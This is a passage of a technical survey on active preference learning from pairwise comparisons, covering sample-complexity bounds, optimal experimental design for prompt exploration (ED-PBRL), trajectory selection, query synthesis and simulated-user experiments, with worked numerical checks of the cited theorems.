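Zhao and Jun therefore set a stricter task. Given a list of pairs, the program must, with probability at least 1 − δ, predict the preferred item in every pair. This means getting the sign of zᵀθ right each time, where z is the difference between the two items' embeddings. No pair may be an exact tie, since a tie has no right answer.

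The difficulty of a list depends on how the program divides its queries among the pairs. Let a_z be the share of queries that go to pair z, and let H(a) be the average Fisher information per answer under those shares. Zhao and Jun define

ρ* = min over a of [ max over z of zᵀH(a)⁻¹z / (zᵀθ)² ]

After t answers, the variance of the estimated gap for pair z is about zᵀH(a)⁻¹z divided by t. The denominator in ρ* is the square of the true gap, so ρ* is the number of answers needed, when they are allocated in the best possible way, for the standard error to be no larger than the true gap for any pair. The G-criterion also uses the largest variance but doesn't divide by the squared gap, so it requires the same precision for a pair with a gap of 3 as for a pair with a gap of 0.1.

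For example, a list might have ten pairs that each test a different weight, where nine weights are 1 and the last is 0.1. Pair i needs 1/(p(1 − p)θᵢ²) answers for its standard error to equal its gap, which is about 5.1 for each easy pair and 401 for the hard one. The total is ρ* ≈ 447 answers, 90% of them for the hard pair. A program that keeps all ten variances equal would need about 4,980 answers.

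These shares depend on θ, which the program doesn't know, so Zhao and Jun approximate them in rounds:

1. In the warm-up, the program chooses queries by the G-criterion and makes a first estimate of θ. It has to know in advance a lower limit on p(1 − p) over all the pairs.
2. In each round, it uses the latest estimate to calculate how to divide the queries so as to settle the pairs still in doubt. It collects new answers and refits θ to that round's answers alone.
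3. It then removes every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1 and halves each round. With high probability, a pair with a true gap of 0.3 is off the list by the end of the fourth round, when the threshold is 0.125.
4. When no pairs are left, it asks all the queries from the rounds again and fits the final θ to the new answers only.

The proof requires the last step because its confidence interval holds only when the choice of queries does not depend on the answers used in the fit. During the rounds, earlier answers determine later queries. Asking the finished list again provides answers that had no influence on the list. This doubles the number of questions asked in the rounds, and it relies heavily on the assumption of fresh noise, because a person who repeats their earlier clicks from memory adds no new information.

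### The upper and lower bounds

Zhao and Jun prove that the algorithm gets every pair right with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out a term for rounding the shares to whole numbers of queries, their upper bound on its label complexity is

c × L × [ r(ρ* + ρ₀) + W ]

Here c is a constant, L is a logarithmic factor that grows with the length of the list and with 1/δ, and r is the number of rounds, about log₂(4/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap. The term ρ₀ covers the answers needed before the confidence interval applies, and W covers the warm-up. Neither depends much on Δ. As Δ shrinks, ρ* grows like 1/Δ² and eventually exceeds both, which is why Zhao and Jun call it the leading term.

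In the ten-pair example, setting δ = 0.05 in Zhao and Jun's formulas gives a ρ₀ of about 224,000, roughly 500 times as large as ρ*. The smallest gap would have to fall below about 0.004 for ρ* to be as large as ρ₀. At that gap, people pick the better item 50.1% of the time, and few applications need to know which item is better. Zhao and Jun say that, to the best of their knowledge, this is the first instance-dependent bound for this task. But the part that depends on the instance makes up most of the bound only when some pairs are nearly tied.

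Their lower bound applies to every strategy that meets the same standard for all θ without ties. Suppose another vector θ′ reverses the sign of one pair. A strategy that is right 95% of the time under both θ and θ′ must collect enough answers to tell them apart, and the difference between the probabilities they predict limits how much evidence each answer provides. On average, the strategy needs at least log(1/(2.4δ)) × T* answers, where T* is calculated by considering every such θ′ and the best way to divide the queries.

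A further theorem connects the two bounds. If no pair has a gap larger than B, and κ_B is the value of p(1 − p) at a gap of B, then

T* ≥ 8κ_B ρ*

So ρ* is at most 1/(8κ_B) times T*. This factor is about 0.64 for B = 1, 1.2 for B = 2 and 19 for B = 5, so ρ* is close to the right measure of difficulty for people with mild or inconsistent preferences, but may overstate how many answers are necessary for people with strong preferences. The theorem compares only ρ* with T*, so it does not show that the warm-up, the number of rounds or the logarithmic factor is necessary.

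### Confidence width minus estimated margin

Because the round-based algorithm is cumbersome, Zhao and Jun also propose a greedy rule that needs no warm-up. For each pair, the program calculates a confidence interval for the gap in scores. Let D be the distance from the estimated gap to either end of the interval. The program asks about the pair with the largest value of

D − |zᵀθ̂|

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero. Suppose one pair has D = 0.8 and an estimated gap of 1.0, while another has D = 0.3 and an estimated gap of 0.1. APO selects by width alone, so it would choose the first pair. But that pair's interval runs from 0.2 to 1.8, so we already know which item the person prefers. The greedy rule selects the second pair, whose interval runs from −0.2 to 0.4 and still contains zero.

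This is consistent with the earlier result that near-ties can be uninformative, because that result was about items that nearly tie because their embeddings are nearly the same. In the ten-pair example, every z has length 1, so an answer about the hard pair is as informative as any other. The goal is also different, since a program that has to get every sign right cannot skip near-ties.

Zhao and Jun prove how much the greedy rule helps on lists like this one, where each of d pairs tests a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is ε. Selecting by width alone takes on the order of d/ε² answers, because the program asks about all the pairs almost equally often until it settles the hardest one. The greedy rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε² answers, because it stops asking about an easy pair once that pair's interval excludes zero. With d = 10 and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 1,000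 and d + 1/ε² is 110.

Those figures leave out constants and logarithms, which are large here. The table includes them for the same ten pairs at 95% confidence, using the formulas in the theorems and their proofs.

| Quantity | Answers |
|---|---|
| Greedy rule, order only | 110 |
| Width-only rule, order only | 1,000 |
| Fewest possible on average, for any strategy | about 1,490 |
| Greedy rule, enough according to the proof | about 64,000 |
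| Width-only rule, enough according to the proof | about 708,000 |
| Warm-up of the round-based algorithm alone | about 1.9 million |

Restoring the constants barely changes the ratio between the two rules, which is about 9 in the first comparison and 11 in the second. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the greedy rule can save most of the questions when a few pairs are much harder than the rest. It provides no evidence of a saving when all the gaps are similar, because the greedy rule then has no easy pairs to skip.

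This theorem is the only guarantee Zhao and Jun give for the greedy rule, and it covers only lists in which each pair tests a separate weight. The proof also uses the confidence interval for queries chosen without using the answers, although the greedy rule does use them. Their tests on recorded human choices provide evidence separate from the proof.

Requiring the correct sign for every pair is also questionable for some purposes. In the example, about 90% of the answers the greedy rule collects are about one pair, where people choose the better item 52.5% of the time and a wrong prediction loses a tenth of a point. Someone who wants to generate pictures a person will like should probably accept that error. Dropping this pair from the list reduces ρ* from 447 to about 46. A natural compromise would be to require correct signs only for pairs whose gap exceeds a chosen tolerance.

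### How much structure helps with ranking

Older work on ranking shows that assumptions about people's preferences can reduce the number of comparisons needed. Without such assumptions, ranking n items takes about n log₂ n comparisons, even when every answer is correct. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons*, assumed that each item is a point in d dimensions and that a person ranks items by their distance from an ideal point. They proved that the number of possible rankings then grows only like n^(2d). Their program goes through the pairs and asks about a pair only if earlier answers do not already imply the result. If all the possible rankings are equally likely, it needs on the order of d log n comparisons on average. If the pairs are instead chosen at random, almost all of them must be compared to find the ranking.

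For 1,000 items in ten dimensions, d log₂ n is about 100, while sorting without the structure takes roughly 8,500 comparisons and the list contains 499,500 pairs. Random selection does so badly because answers about other pairs can't determine the order of two items that are neighbours in the ranking. The program has to draw every such pair, and it is unlikely to have done so until it has gone through most of the list. However, the d log n result depends on consistent answers. One wrong click can make the program infer wrong results for many pairs, which it then never asks about.

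By contrast, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, use no embeddings and let each pair of items have its own probability that one beats the other, as long as answers are independent. They rank each item by its win rate, the chance that it beats a randomly chosen other item. Their program repeatedly compares each item with random opponents and keeps a confidence interval around its win rate. Once the interval places the item in, say, the top ten, the program stops asking about it.

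Their first theorem shows that finding the top k items takes on the order of the sum of 1/(distance from the cut-off)² over all items, up to logarithmic factors, in comparisons. No active method can do much better when all the probabilities are close to one half. A method that compares random pairs needs about n log n/(gap at the cut-off)² comparisons, because it measures every item as precisely as the ones next to the cut-off.

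Suppose 100 items have win rates spaced 0.001 apart and we want the top ten. Ignoring constants and logarithms, active selection takes about 3.2 million comparisons and random selection takes 100 million. In general, the saving can be as large as a factor of n. It disappears when the top items all tie with each other and the remaining items do too, since every item is then equally far from the cut-off. As in the results of Zhao and Jun, active selection saves the most when a few decisions are hard and the rest are easy.

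A second, more surprising theorem of Heckel and colleagues shows that knowing people follow the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as every choice probability stays away from 0 and 1. Knowing the model can help a lot when answers are almost certain, because ranking then becomes ordinary sorting. Finding the best of n items then takes on the order of n log n comparisons with a sorting method and n² log n with their method. In simulations with ten items, two algorithms that rely on such models failed much more often once some of the probabilities no longer fit the models, while their method kept working.

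A linear score may still be useful. The Bradley–Terry model in that theorem gives each item a separate score, so it has n unknowns instead of the d weights of a preference vector. The theorem suggests that methods in this field need fewer questions mainly because of the embedding, and only slightly because of the logistic formula.

In *Active classification with comparison queries*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) study a program that can ask whether a person liked a restaurant or which of two restaurants they liked more. It must work out which of n restaurants the person likes, assuming that every answer is correct and that the person likes a restaurant when its linear score is above zero. If each restaurant's embedding has two numbers, the program needs only about log n questions, whereas without comparisons it may have to ask about nearly every restaurant.

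In three or more dimensions, some lists require on the order of n questions even when both kinds of question are allowed. Kane and colleagues show that the number grows only with the logarithm of n if no item is too close to the border between liked and disliked. It is then about d × log(1/m) × log n, where m is the distance of the closest item from the border divided by the length of the longest embedding. For a million restaurants, ten dimensions and m = 0.01, this is about 1,300 questions, ignoring constants and smaller factors. That would be far fewer than a million, but the guarantee assumes noise-free answers, which people are unlikely to give when judging taste.

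### Predicting choices and recovering weights

In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) separate two goals that the other papers often treat as one. The first is to predict which item a person truly prefers in new pairs from the same source as the old ones, and the second is to recover the weights. They assume that the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, and they write m for the number of weights.

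With passive learning, where the pairs arrive at random, the program needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε answers for an error rate of ε if the answers contain no noise. With Bradley–Terry noise, Ge and colleagues prove that no method is efficient for every possible source of pairs. Their counterexample is a source that keeps supplying one pair of almost identical items, so the answers are almost coin tosses. If the pairs are spread smoothly over the embedding space, the number of answers needed is again polynomial in m and 1/ε. The negative result comes partly from the error measure, which counts a wrong prediction on a near-tie as a full mistake.

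Recovering the weights passively can be impossible even without noise. Suppose that in every pair, one picture is both warmer and more detailed than the other. Since neither weight is negative, the person always picks that picture, and the answers are the same whatever the weights are.

Noise helps here if it follows a known formula. Take a pair with z = (1, 0.1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person with weights (0.7, 0.3) picks the first picture 67% of the time, while a person with weights (0.3, 0.7) picks it 59% of the time, so we can tell them apart with enough answers. Ge and colleagues cite a theorem by Zhu and colleagues showing that, if random pairs vary enough in every direction, the error of the maximum-likelihood weights falls like √(m/n) after n answers. They also extend the theorem to other kinds of noise.

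Under the Bradley–Terry model, random selection eventually recovers θ, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, as in the bound for APO. Active selection can improve the coverage of rare directions. If lighting has one hundredth of the variance of colour in randomly drawn pairs, learning the weight on lighting as well as the weight on colour takes about a hundred times as many answers. The unusual prompt of Das and colleagues is an extreme case, because its direction appears in only one prompt out of N.

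Ge and colleagues then let the program choose its queries freely. Without noise, it can find the weights by binary search. Each question splits the range of possible values along one dimension roughly in half, and the answer rules out one side. The theorem gives a total on the order of m log(√m/ε) questions to estimate m weights with an error of ε. With ten weights and ε = 0.01, this is about 83 questions, using a base-2 logarithm and ignoring constants. Without noise, active learning can therefore estimate the weights with few questions, which passive learning sometimes cannot do with any number.

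When answers are noisy, the program repeats each question and takes the majority answer, unless the vote is so close that the weights must lie near the dividing line. By the theorem, the number of queries is on the order of log(1/δ)/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the choice probability at a gap of ε/√(m − 1). Under the Bradley–Terry model, 1/(p₀ − ½)² is approximately 16(m − 1)/ε². This grows with m and 1/ε in the same way as the passive bound for well-spread pairs, so binary search loses its large advantage.

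The repetitions are also impractical. For ten weights and an error of 0.1, the constants in the proof require about 170,000 repeats to be 95% sure of the result of a single vote. To halve the range each time, the program needs an item with whatever embedding the search requires, and a fixed list will rarely contain one.

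## Guarantees when the images and text are constructed

Selection rules such as APO calculate a value for every pair on a list, which is impossible with a trillion possible prompts. Schacht and colleagues instead optimize the exploration policies that write the prompts. They prove theorems about the error and computation of their method, ED-PBRL (experimental design in preference-based reinforcement learning).

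### A prompt as a series of decisions

ED-PBRL treats writing a prompt as a *Markov decision process*, reinforcement learning's standard model of a task done in steps. At each step, a policy uses the current state to choose an action, which leads to the next state. The image experiments have six steps. The state is the number of the slot in the prompt to fill, and the action is the token chosen for it.

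Four exploration policies each write one prompt, and the four prompts together make up an *episode*. The person answers after every step, first choosing among images of four subjects, then among images of the same subjects with an ambience added, and so on until all six slots are full. Ten episodes therefore produce sixty answers. Most of the theory covers a simpler question, in which the person compares only the four newest tokens.

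Ideally, the program would find the policies whose questions have the largest expected Fisher information. It cannot calculate this expectation directly, because the information depends on the unknown θ and must be averaged over every set of four prompts that the policies might generate.

### From whole prompts to visitation measures

For these prompts, a policy's *visitation measure* gives the probability that it uses each token in each slot. If a question compares only the newest tokens, the earlier ones don't affect the information it provides. Schacht and colleagues prove that averaging over whole prompts then gives the same result as averaging over tokens drawn from the visitation measures, as long as the policies draw independently. In the earlier example, 600 probabilities per policy can therefore replace the 10¹² prompts.

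The second step is the neutral guess of 1/K, which removes θ. What remains is an average over sets of tokens, and 100 tokens already make 100⁴, or 100 million, ordered sets of four for a single slot. Because all the items now have equal weight, the average appears to reduce to a formula that needs only the individual probabilities. For step h, the result is

Ĩ_h = Φᵀ [ (1/K) Σ_q diag(d_q) − d̄ d̄ᵀ ] Φ

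Each row of the matrix Φ is one embedding, and d_q is the visitation measure of policy q at step h. The operator diag places a measure's probabilities on the diagonal of a matrix, and d̄ is the average of the K visitation measures. The formula gives the covariance matrix of the embedding of one item drawn from d̄. The program sums Ĩ_h over the six steps, multiplies the sum by the number of episodes, and adds the penalty λ to each diagonal entry.

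One of the design criteria then turns the matrix into a number to optimize. For the V-criterion in the image experiments, the paper's main text gives the base prompts as the target set, but its appendix uses differences between tokens for the same slot and leaves out the subjects.

### Searching for the best policies

Mixing two valid visitation measures produces another valid one, so they form a convex set. Schacht and colleagues also prove that the value of a design is a concave function of the visitation measures if the criterion is concave and never decreases as information increases. The usual forms of the D, A and V criteria meet both conditions. A concave function on a convex set has no local maximum below the global one, so a search that keeps improving the design cannot get stuck at an inferior one.

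They search with the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. Each iteration has three steps:

1. The program calculates how much the criterion would rise if a policy used each token slightly more often. This number becomes the token's reward.
2. It finds the policy with the highest total reward, which is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.
3. It mixes this policy into the current one, in whatever proportion raises the criterion most.

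Apart from a constant, a token's reward is the squared distance of its embedding from the current average, with more weight on directions where more information would most improve the criterion. Suppose three tokens have the one-number embeddings 0, 0.4 and 1 and start with equal probabilities. Their average is 0.47, so the token at 1 is farthest away. The best mixture raises its probability from 33% to 47%, which moves the average to 0.575. Now the token at 0 is farthest away, so the search raises its probability next. The search approaches a design that uses the two outer tokens half the time each and almost never uses the middle one.

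In the image experiments, the reinforcement-learning problem is trivial. The state contains only the slot number, so the choice in one slot doesn't restrict the next, and the best policy takes the highest-reward token in each slot. Finding the best policy is much harder for a language model, because the state is all the text so far and the number of possible states grows exponentially with length.

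After n iterations, the value of the design is at most 2C/(n + 2) below the maximum, where C measures how sharply the criterion curves. The experiments use 100 iterations, so the shortfall is at most C/51. Schacht and colleagues give no value for C, but the shortfall can be bounded in practice without it. Because the criterion is concave, the shortfall is never larger than the gain predicted from the rewards for switching entirely to the new policy.

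The theorem requires an exact solution to the reinforcement-learning problem and a valid starting point. The published pseudocode starts with every probability at zero, which is not a valid distribution. Starting with equal probabilities would fix this.

The ten-minute calculation mentioned earlier, for about 5,000 tokens on one NVIDIA A100, works out at about six seconds per iteration.

### A check with two items

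The formula for Ĩ_h does not equal the average it is meant to simplify, as a small calculation that is not in the paper shows. Say there are two policies and two items, A and B, whose embeddings differ by z. Under the neutral guess, a question has information 0.25 zzᵀ if it shows A and B, and none if it shows the same item twice. The table compares the multiple of zzᵀ found by averaging over the questions directly with the multiple given by the formula.

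| First policy | Second policy | Direct average | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always B | Always A | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A or B at random | A or B at random | 0.125 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the policies show identical items half the time, so the direct average is half as large. The formula does not reflect this because it depends only on d̄, which is 50% A and 50% B in every row.

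The discrepancy comes from one line of the proof. The information in a question contains a product of embeddings for every pair of policies q and q′. If q and q′ are different, their draws are independent, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages. Although the proof includes this condition, it uses the rule for every term, even those where q and q′ are the same policy. The rule fails for these terms because a policy's item is not independent of itself. For example, if a number is 0 or 1 with equal probability, its square averages 0.5, while the square of its average is 0.25. The formula is therefore too large by 1/K times the average covariance within the policies.

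For a given d̄, any increase in variety within each policy reduces the differences between policies by the same amount. The objective therefore doesn't favour policies that differ, although Schacht and colleagues describe it as favouring both variety within policies and differences between them. Every policy gets the same rewards in each iteration. In the pseudocode, the policies also start from the same values and share one mixing proportion, so they remain identical unless the program breaks ties between equally good tokens differently for each policy. If they remain identical, the person sees four independent draws from one distribution.

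Replacing the formula with the direct average would lose the guarantee of a global maximum. If the two policies pick A with probabilities a and b, they show different items with probability a + b − 2ab. This probability is 1 in each of the first two rows but 0.5 halfway between them, so it is not concave, because a concave function cannot dip between two equally high points.

So the concavity and convergence theorems apply to the formula, but the design they lead to may not be the most informative. The loss is limited because the direct average is at least 1 − 1/K of the formula in every direction. With four policies, the design keeps at least three quarters of the best possible value under the A- and V-criteria, so the variance it aims to reduce is at most a third larger than necessary. With two policies, that variance could be twice as large as necessary.

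Identical policies lose the full quarter. Random selection loses the same share if it also draws all four items from one distribution, so the mistake should have little effect on the comparison between the two. After the search, a program could also recover much of the loss without changing d̄ by sorting the tokens into groups with similar embeddings and giving each policy one group.

### The bound on the error of the estimate

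To link information to accuracy, Schacht and colleagues prove that

average of (θ̂ − θ\*)(θ̂ − θ\*)ᵀ ⪯ (1 − r)⁻⁴ I_λ(θ\*)⁻¹

Here θ\* is the true preference vector, I_λ(θ\*) is the total Fisher information plus λ in every direction, and ⪯ means the inequality holds in every direction. The classical Cramér–Rao bound gives a minimum variance for unbiased estimates. This theorem gives a maximum for the penalized estimate, but only under two strong assumptions.

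The first assumption is that θ̂ is within a distance r of θ\*, with r below 1, whatever answers the person gives. The distance is measured relative to the Fisher information, so for a single weight it is the number of standard errors between θ̂ and θ\*. The bound grows quickly with r because it includes the factor (1 − r)⁻⁴, which is about 1.5 for r = 0.1, 16 for r = 0.5 and 10,000 for r = 0.9.

Schacht and colleagues expect the assumption to hold with high probability when there are enough answers. But more answers shrink the error and the standard error at the same rate. By large-sample theory, the estimate of a single weight is more than one standard error from the truth about 32% of the time, however many answers there are. With 768 well-measured weights, the combined distance is typically about √768, or 28, standard errors. A heavy penalty can keep the distance small by holding the estimate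 near zero, but then the bound applies to an estimate that barely reflects the answers.

The second assumption is that ‖θ\*‖² is at most 1/λ. The experiments with simulated preferences don't meet it. They set λ to 100, which limits θ\* to a length of 0.1, but their θ\* has length 1. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't help, because it changes λ and ‖θ\*‖² by opposite factors and leaves their product the same. A person whose θ\* satisfied the assumption would choose almost at random. With embeddings of length 1, their scores for two items could differ by at most 0.2, so they would pick the better item at most 55% of the time.

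The proof works without the second assumption if we multiply the bound by λ‖θ\*‖², which is 100 here. However, the bound is then nearly useless in directions where the questions carry little information, because it allows a squared error of more than 1 there. Ignoring every answer and setting all the weights to zero would give a squared error of at most 1.

Even if both assumptions held, the theorem would apply equally to randomly drawn questions. It shows that more information is better, so ED-PBRL's advantage depends on how much more information its questions carry than random ones. What matters is also the true information at θ\*, while the design maximizes an approximation based on the neutral guess.

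A short questionnaire limits what any design can achieve. Each embedding has length 1, so an answer adds at most 1 to the trace of the Fisher information. The variances of an unbiased estimate of d weights from n answers must therefore add up to at least d²/n. The longest simulated runs have 110 episodes, or 660 answers, so the total variance for 768 weights would be at least 894, while the squared length of θ\* is only 1. Reducing the total variance to 1 would take about 590,000 answers. Useful results from a few hundred answers therefore depend on the penalty and on a criterion that concentrates on a few important directions.

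### Questions about partial prompts

ED-PBRL designs its questions as if people compared only the newest tokens, but people in the experiments see images of the whole prompt so far. A further theorem shows that if the embedding of a partial prompt is the sum of its tokens' embeddings, questions about partial prompts carry at least a quarter as much information as questions about the newest tokens. The theorem also relies on the neutral guess.

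The information can fall because a later token may cancel an earlier one. If one prompt gains an advantage of 1 in warmth at the first step and loses it at the second, questions about the tokens alone vary warmth twice, while questions about partial prompts vary it only once. The information can also rise, because an early difference that no later token cancels appears in every later question. For six steps, the formula in the proof gives a factor between 0.27 and 17, depending on the direction. So the theorem guarantees a minimum, but another design could in principle do about 65 times as well on partial prompts.

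CLIP embeddings do not satisfy the condition. The experiments scale the embedding of every token and partial prompt to length 1. The sum of two vectors of length 1 also has length 1 only if they are 120 degrees apart, so additivity would require each new token's embedding to point partly against the embedding of the prompt before it. There is no reason to expect this of tokens like "sunny" and "watercolour".

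### Language models as exploration policies

A second version of ED-PBRL uses language models as its exploration policies, which removes the need for a fixed vocabulary. Schacht and colleagues start with four copies of MagicPrompt, a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on about 80,000 image prompts. Each copy can write any prompt, so the program adjusts the networks' weights instead of optimizing a table of token probabilities.

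It does this with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. In each iteration, the four models write eight episodes of eight-word prompts. The program embeds every partial prompt with CLIP, adds up the information and takes the logarithm of the determinant, so this version uses the D-criterion. It repeats the process eight times and compares each result with the average of the eight. The update then makes prompts more likely if their result was above average and less likely if it was below. An iteration uses 256 prompts, and all 200 iterations use about 51,000. The program doesn't have to turn any of them into images until the person starts answering.

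This version avoids two of the problems above. The program embeds the partial prompts themselves, so the embeddings don't have to be additive. It also calculates the information from the four prompts that would appear together, so identical prompts contribute no information and the models gain from writing different ones.

The optimization is no longer convex, because the criterion is not concave in the weights of a neural network. The search can therefore stop at a design that is only locally best, and there is no bound on how far it falls short of the best design. REINFORCE updates are also noisy, because each one uses only eight results. In a check without any preference answers, the criterion rose during training, but this does not show how close it came to the maximum.

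### Selecting from trajectories already generated

Anyone can write down any prompt, but to ask about a sequence of movements, a robot first has to find a policy that produces it. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) study this harder problem in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A person compares two *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions, and each trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its features.

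APO searches a list for the pair whose difference in score is most uncertain. The same search over policies is computationally intractable, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use randomness instead. In each round, their first algorithm draws a random θ from a distribution that is wide in the directions we know little about, and trains a policy that would be best if this θ were correct. It then asks the person to compare one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous round's policy. θ varies most between draws in the uncertain directions, so the two trajectories tend to differ in those directions.

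After T rounds, the final policy falls short of the best one by at most the order of

√(κd³/T)

up to logarithms, where κ again grows with how predictable answers can become. The bound for APO was d√(κ/T), which is smaller by a factor of √d. Reaching the same error can therefore take d times as many answers, or 768 times as many for an embedding of CLIP's size. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe the extra √d as inherent to this kind of random exploration. Their theorem assumes access to a reinforcement-learning method that reliably finds a nearly optimal policy for any given θ, and the algorithm has to run that method in every round.

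A second algorithm adds optimal design. It collects pairs of trajectories without asking about them until the determinant of the design matrix has grown by a set factor. This matrix is the sum of zzᵀ plus the usual λ. The algorithm then selects questions from the batch by repeatedly choosing the pair that raises the determinant most, and stops when the determinant matches the value it would have after asking about every pair once. This greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain in the log-determinant. It may choose the same pair more than once, which has little value if the person remembers their answer.

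Batches make the process easier for people because they can answer all the questions in a batch at the same time. The theorem allows at most 56 batches if there are ten weights and 1,000 rounds, λ is 2, no trajectory has a feature vector longer than 1, and the program waits for the determinant to double.

The second algorithm has a guarantee on *regret*, the total shortfall in score across all the trajectories it generates. This guarantee matches the first algorithm's up to a constant, so selecting questions does not seriously weaken it. But there is no proof that selecting questions reduces the number of answers needed. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in the worst case, any method with regret of order √T needs on the order of T answers. Their evidence for a reduction comes from a simulated cart that balances a pole, with preferences generated from the task's built-in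 reward. Over ten runs, the version with optimal design performed best and asked far fewer questions.

Schacht and colleagues criticize this approach for selecting from an exponentially large set of trajectories, working only with the D-criterion, and the factor √κ. The first objection doesn't match the published algorithm, which searches only the pairs in the current batch. A fairer comparison is that this approach can select only from the items its random exploration produced, while ED-PBRL optimizes the source of the items. The second objection is correct, because the 63% guarantee relies on a property of the log-determinant.

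The third is weaker than it looks. ED-PBRL's error bound has no κ because it uses the information at the true θ\*, which already includes the factor p(1 − p) for each answer to a pair. The design replaces this factor with 0.25, so it can overstate the true information by a factor of up to κ/4. When θ\* and the embeddings have length 1, κ/4 is about 2.4, and it grows exponentially with the length of θ\*.

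### Constructing a pair in the embedding space

How much information a question provides also depends on how reliably people answer it. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* that comparisons are unreliable when two items are nearly identical or so different that there is no common basis for comparison. The Bradley–Terry model accounts only for the first case. Their method, Info-Synth, includes both in its formula for the person's answers.

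It represents the person as a point w in the embedding space, and they prefer whichever item is closer to it. Let A be the squared distance from w to item q, and B the squared distance from w to item p. The *confidence-aware response model* is

P(p over q) = logistic[ (A − B) / (σ₀√(A² + B²)) ]

where logistic is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model and σ₀ sets the overall noise. The formula assumes that people judge large distances less precisely, so only the ratio of A to B matters. If both items move far away from the person while staying the same distance apart, the answer becomes a coin toss.

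The table shows the effect for two items on opposite sides of a midpoint. The person is one unit from the midpoint, toward the first item, and σ₀ is 1. The middle column uses the same distances with constant noise, so the gap in scores is A − B.

| Distance of each item from the midpoint | First item chosen, constant noise | First item chosen, confidence-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 57% |
| 1 | 98% | 73% |
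| 10 | over 99.9% | 57% |

With less noise, the penalty for distant items mostly disappears. At σ₀ = 0.1, the last entry rises from 57% to 94%. Nadagouda and colleagues support their model with examples and intuition, not with data on how people answer pairs at different distances, so it is still unclear whether the model describes people better than Bradley–Terry.

Info-Synth approximates what it knows about w as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and it constructs the next pair in three steps to make the mutual information large:

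1. It places the midpoint of the two items at μ, so that either answer is equally likely beforehand.
2. It separates the items along the direction in which w is most uncertain.
3. It finds the best distance with a one-dimensional search. A rough guide is that each item should be √(trace of Σ) from the midpoint.

Suppose w has two coordinates with variances 4 and 1. The items then differ only in the first coordinate, and each is about √5 (2.2) from the midpoint. If later answers reduce both variances to 0.25, this distance falls to about 0.7. The questions therefore start with broad contrasts and become finer.

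This construction has less theoretical support than one might expect from the formulas. It optimizes the two parts of the mutual information separately, choosing the midpoint first and then the direction and distance, so a different midpoint might make the total larger. The proof about the direction uses the expected size of the term inside the logistic function in place of the entropy of the answer. Nadagouda and colleagues do not list a bound on the number of answers among their contributions.

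The gain in computing time is clearer. With d dimensions and S random samples of w, constructing a pair takes on the order of Sd² operations, while evaluating P existing pairs takes on the order of PSd. A list of 500 items contains 124,750 pairs, so evaluating them all in ten dimensions takes about 12,500 times as many operations as constructing one pair, ignoring constant factors.

A constructed pair is only a pair of points, which is enough when every point corresponds to a usable item. For example, Nadagouda and colleagues apply their method to the settings of a robot's controller, which can take any value within a range. With images and text, there may be no item with the required embedding, so the program has to find a similar pair on an existing list. Replacing each point with its nearest neighbour can work badly, because both replacements may be close to their targets and still differ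 from each other in the wrong direction.

They propose two ways to find a replacement. Both first shorten the list of pairs, then calculate the exact mutual information for those that remain. *Pair M-dist* estimates how quickly the mutual information falls as the two points move away from the constructed pair, and keeps the pairs with the smallest estimated loss. It assumes the constructed pair is exactly the best one. It also needs a matrix with 2d rows and columns (1,536 for CLIP), so they recommend it for embeddings with few dimensions.

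*Pair Opt-dist* is a simpler method that keeps pairs whose midpoint is close to μ and whose difference is close to the ideal one. Nadagouda and colleagues use it for text summaries with embeddings of 128 numbers, keeping either 60% or 20% of the pairs. The exact calculations take most of the time, so keeping 20% makes selection at most about five times faster than checking the whole list. The program still has to process every pair once, which rules out a vocabulary with a trillion possible prompts. For images and text, Info-Synth therefore speeds up choosing from a pool, while ED-PBRL can produce prompts that were never on a list.

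## Experiments with simulated users

A *simulated user* is a formula or a language model that answers queries in place of a person. When the user is a formula, researchers set its preference vector θ, so they can measure how far an estimate is from the true value. They cannot do this with people, because a person's true θ is unknown.

Simulation also makes it easy to repeat an experiment. Schacht and colleagues tested ED-PBRL, their method for designing prompts to ask about, on three formula users with 25 runs each. Each run used up to 660 answers, and random selection used as many again, for a total of up to 99,000. At 10.7 seconds per answer, the time one comparison took in the survey of paintings described earlier, people would need nearly 300 hours to give that many answers.

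The main weakness of formula users is that their answers often come from the same model that the program fits to those answers. The program's assumptions about how users choose are then correct, and its only difficulty is having too few answers. Such a test can show that a selection rule works when its assumptions hold, but we need people's answers to find out whether the assumptions hold for people.

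### How the noise formula affects the result

The choice of noise formula can determine which selection rule looks best. Nadagouda and colleagues describe several ways to model the noise in a person's answers when the person prefers whichever item is closer to their ideal point. With constant noise, only the gap in squared distances matters. Other formulas divide this gap by the distance between the items, or multiply it by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the items move apart. In their own confidence-aware model, people judge large distances less precisely.

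The table applies each formula to a person whose ideal point is half a unit from the midpoint between two items, toward the first. All noise constants are 1.

| Noise formula | First item chosen, items 1 unit apart | First item chosen, items 4 units apart |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 73% | 98% |
| Divided by distance | 62% | 62% |
| Shrinking exponentially | 53% | 50% |
| Confidence-aware | 73% | 65% |

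If a rule favours distant pairs, the model would learn quickly from the first user and almost nothing from the third. A useful safeguard is to generate the answers with one formula and fit a model that assumes a different one.

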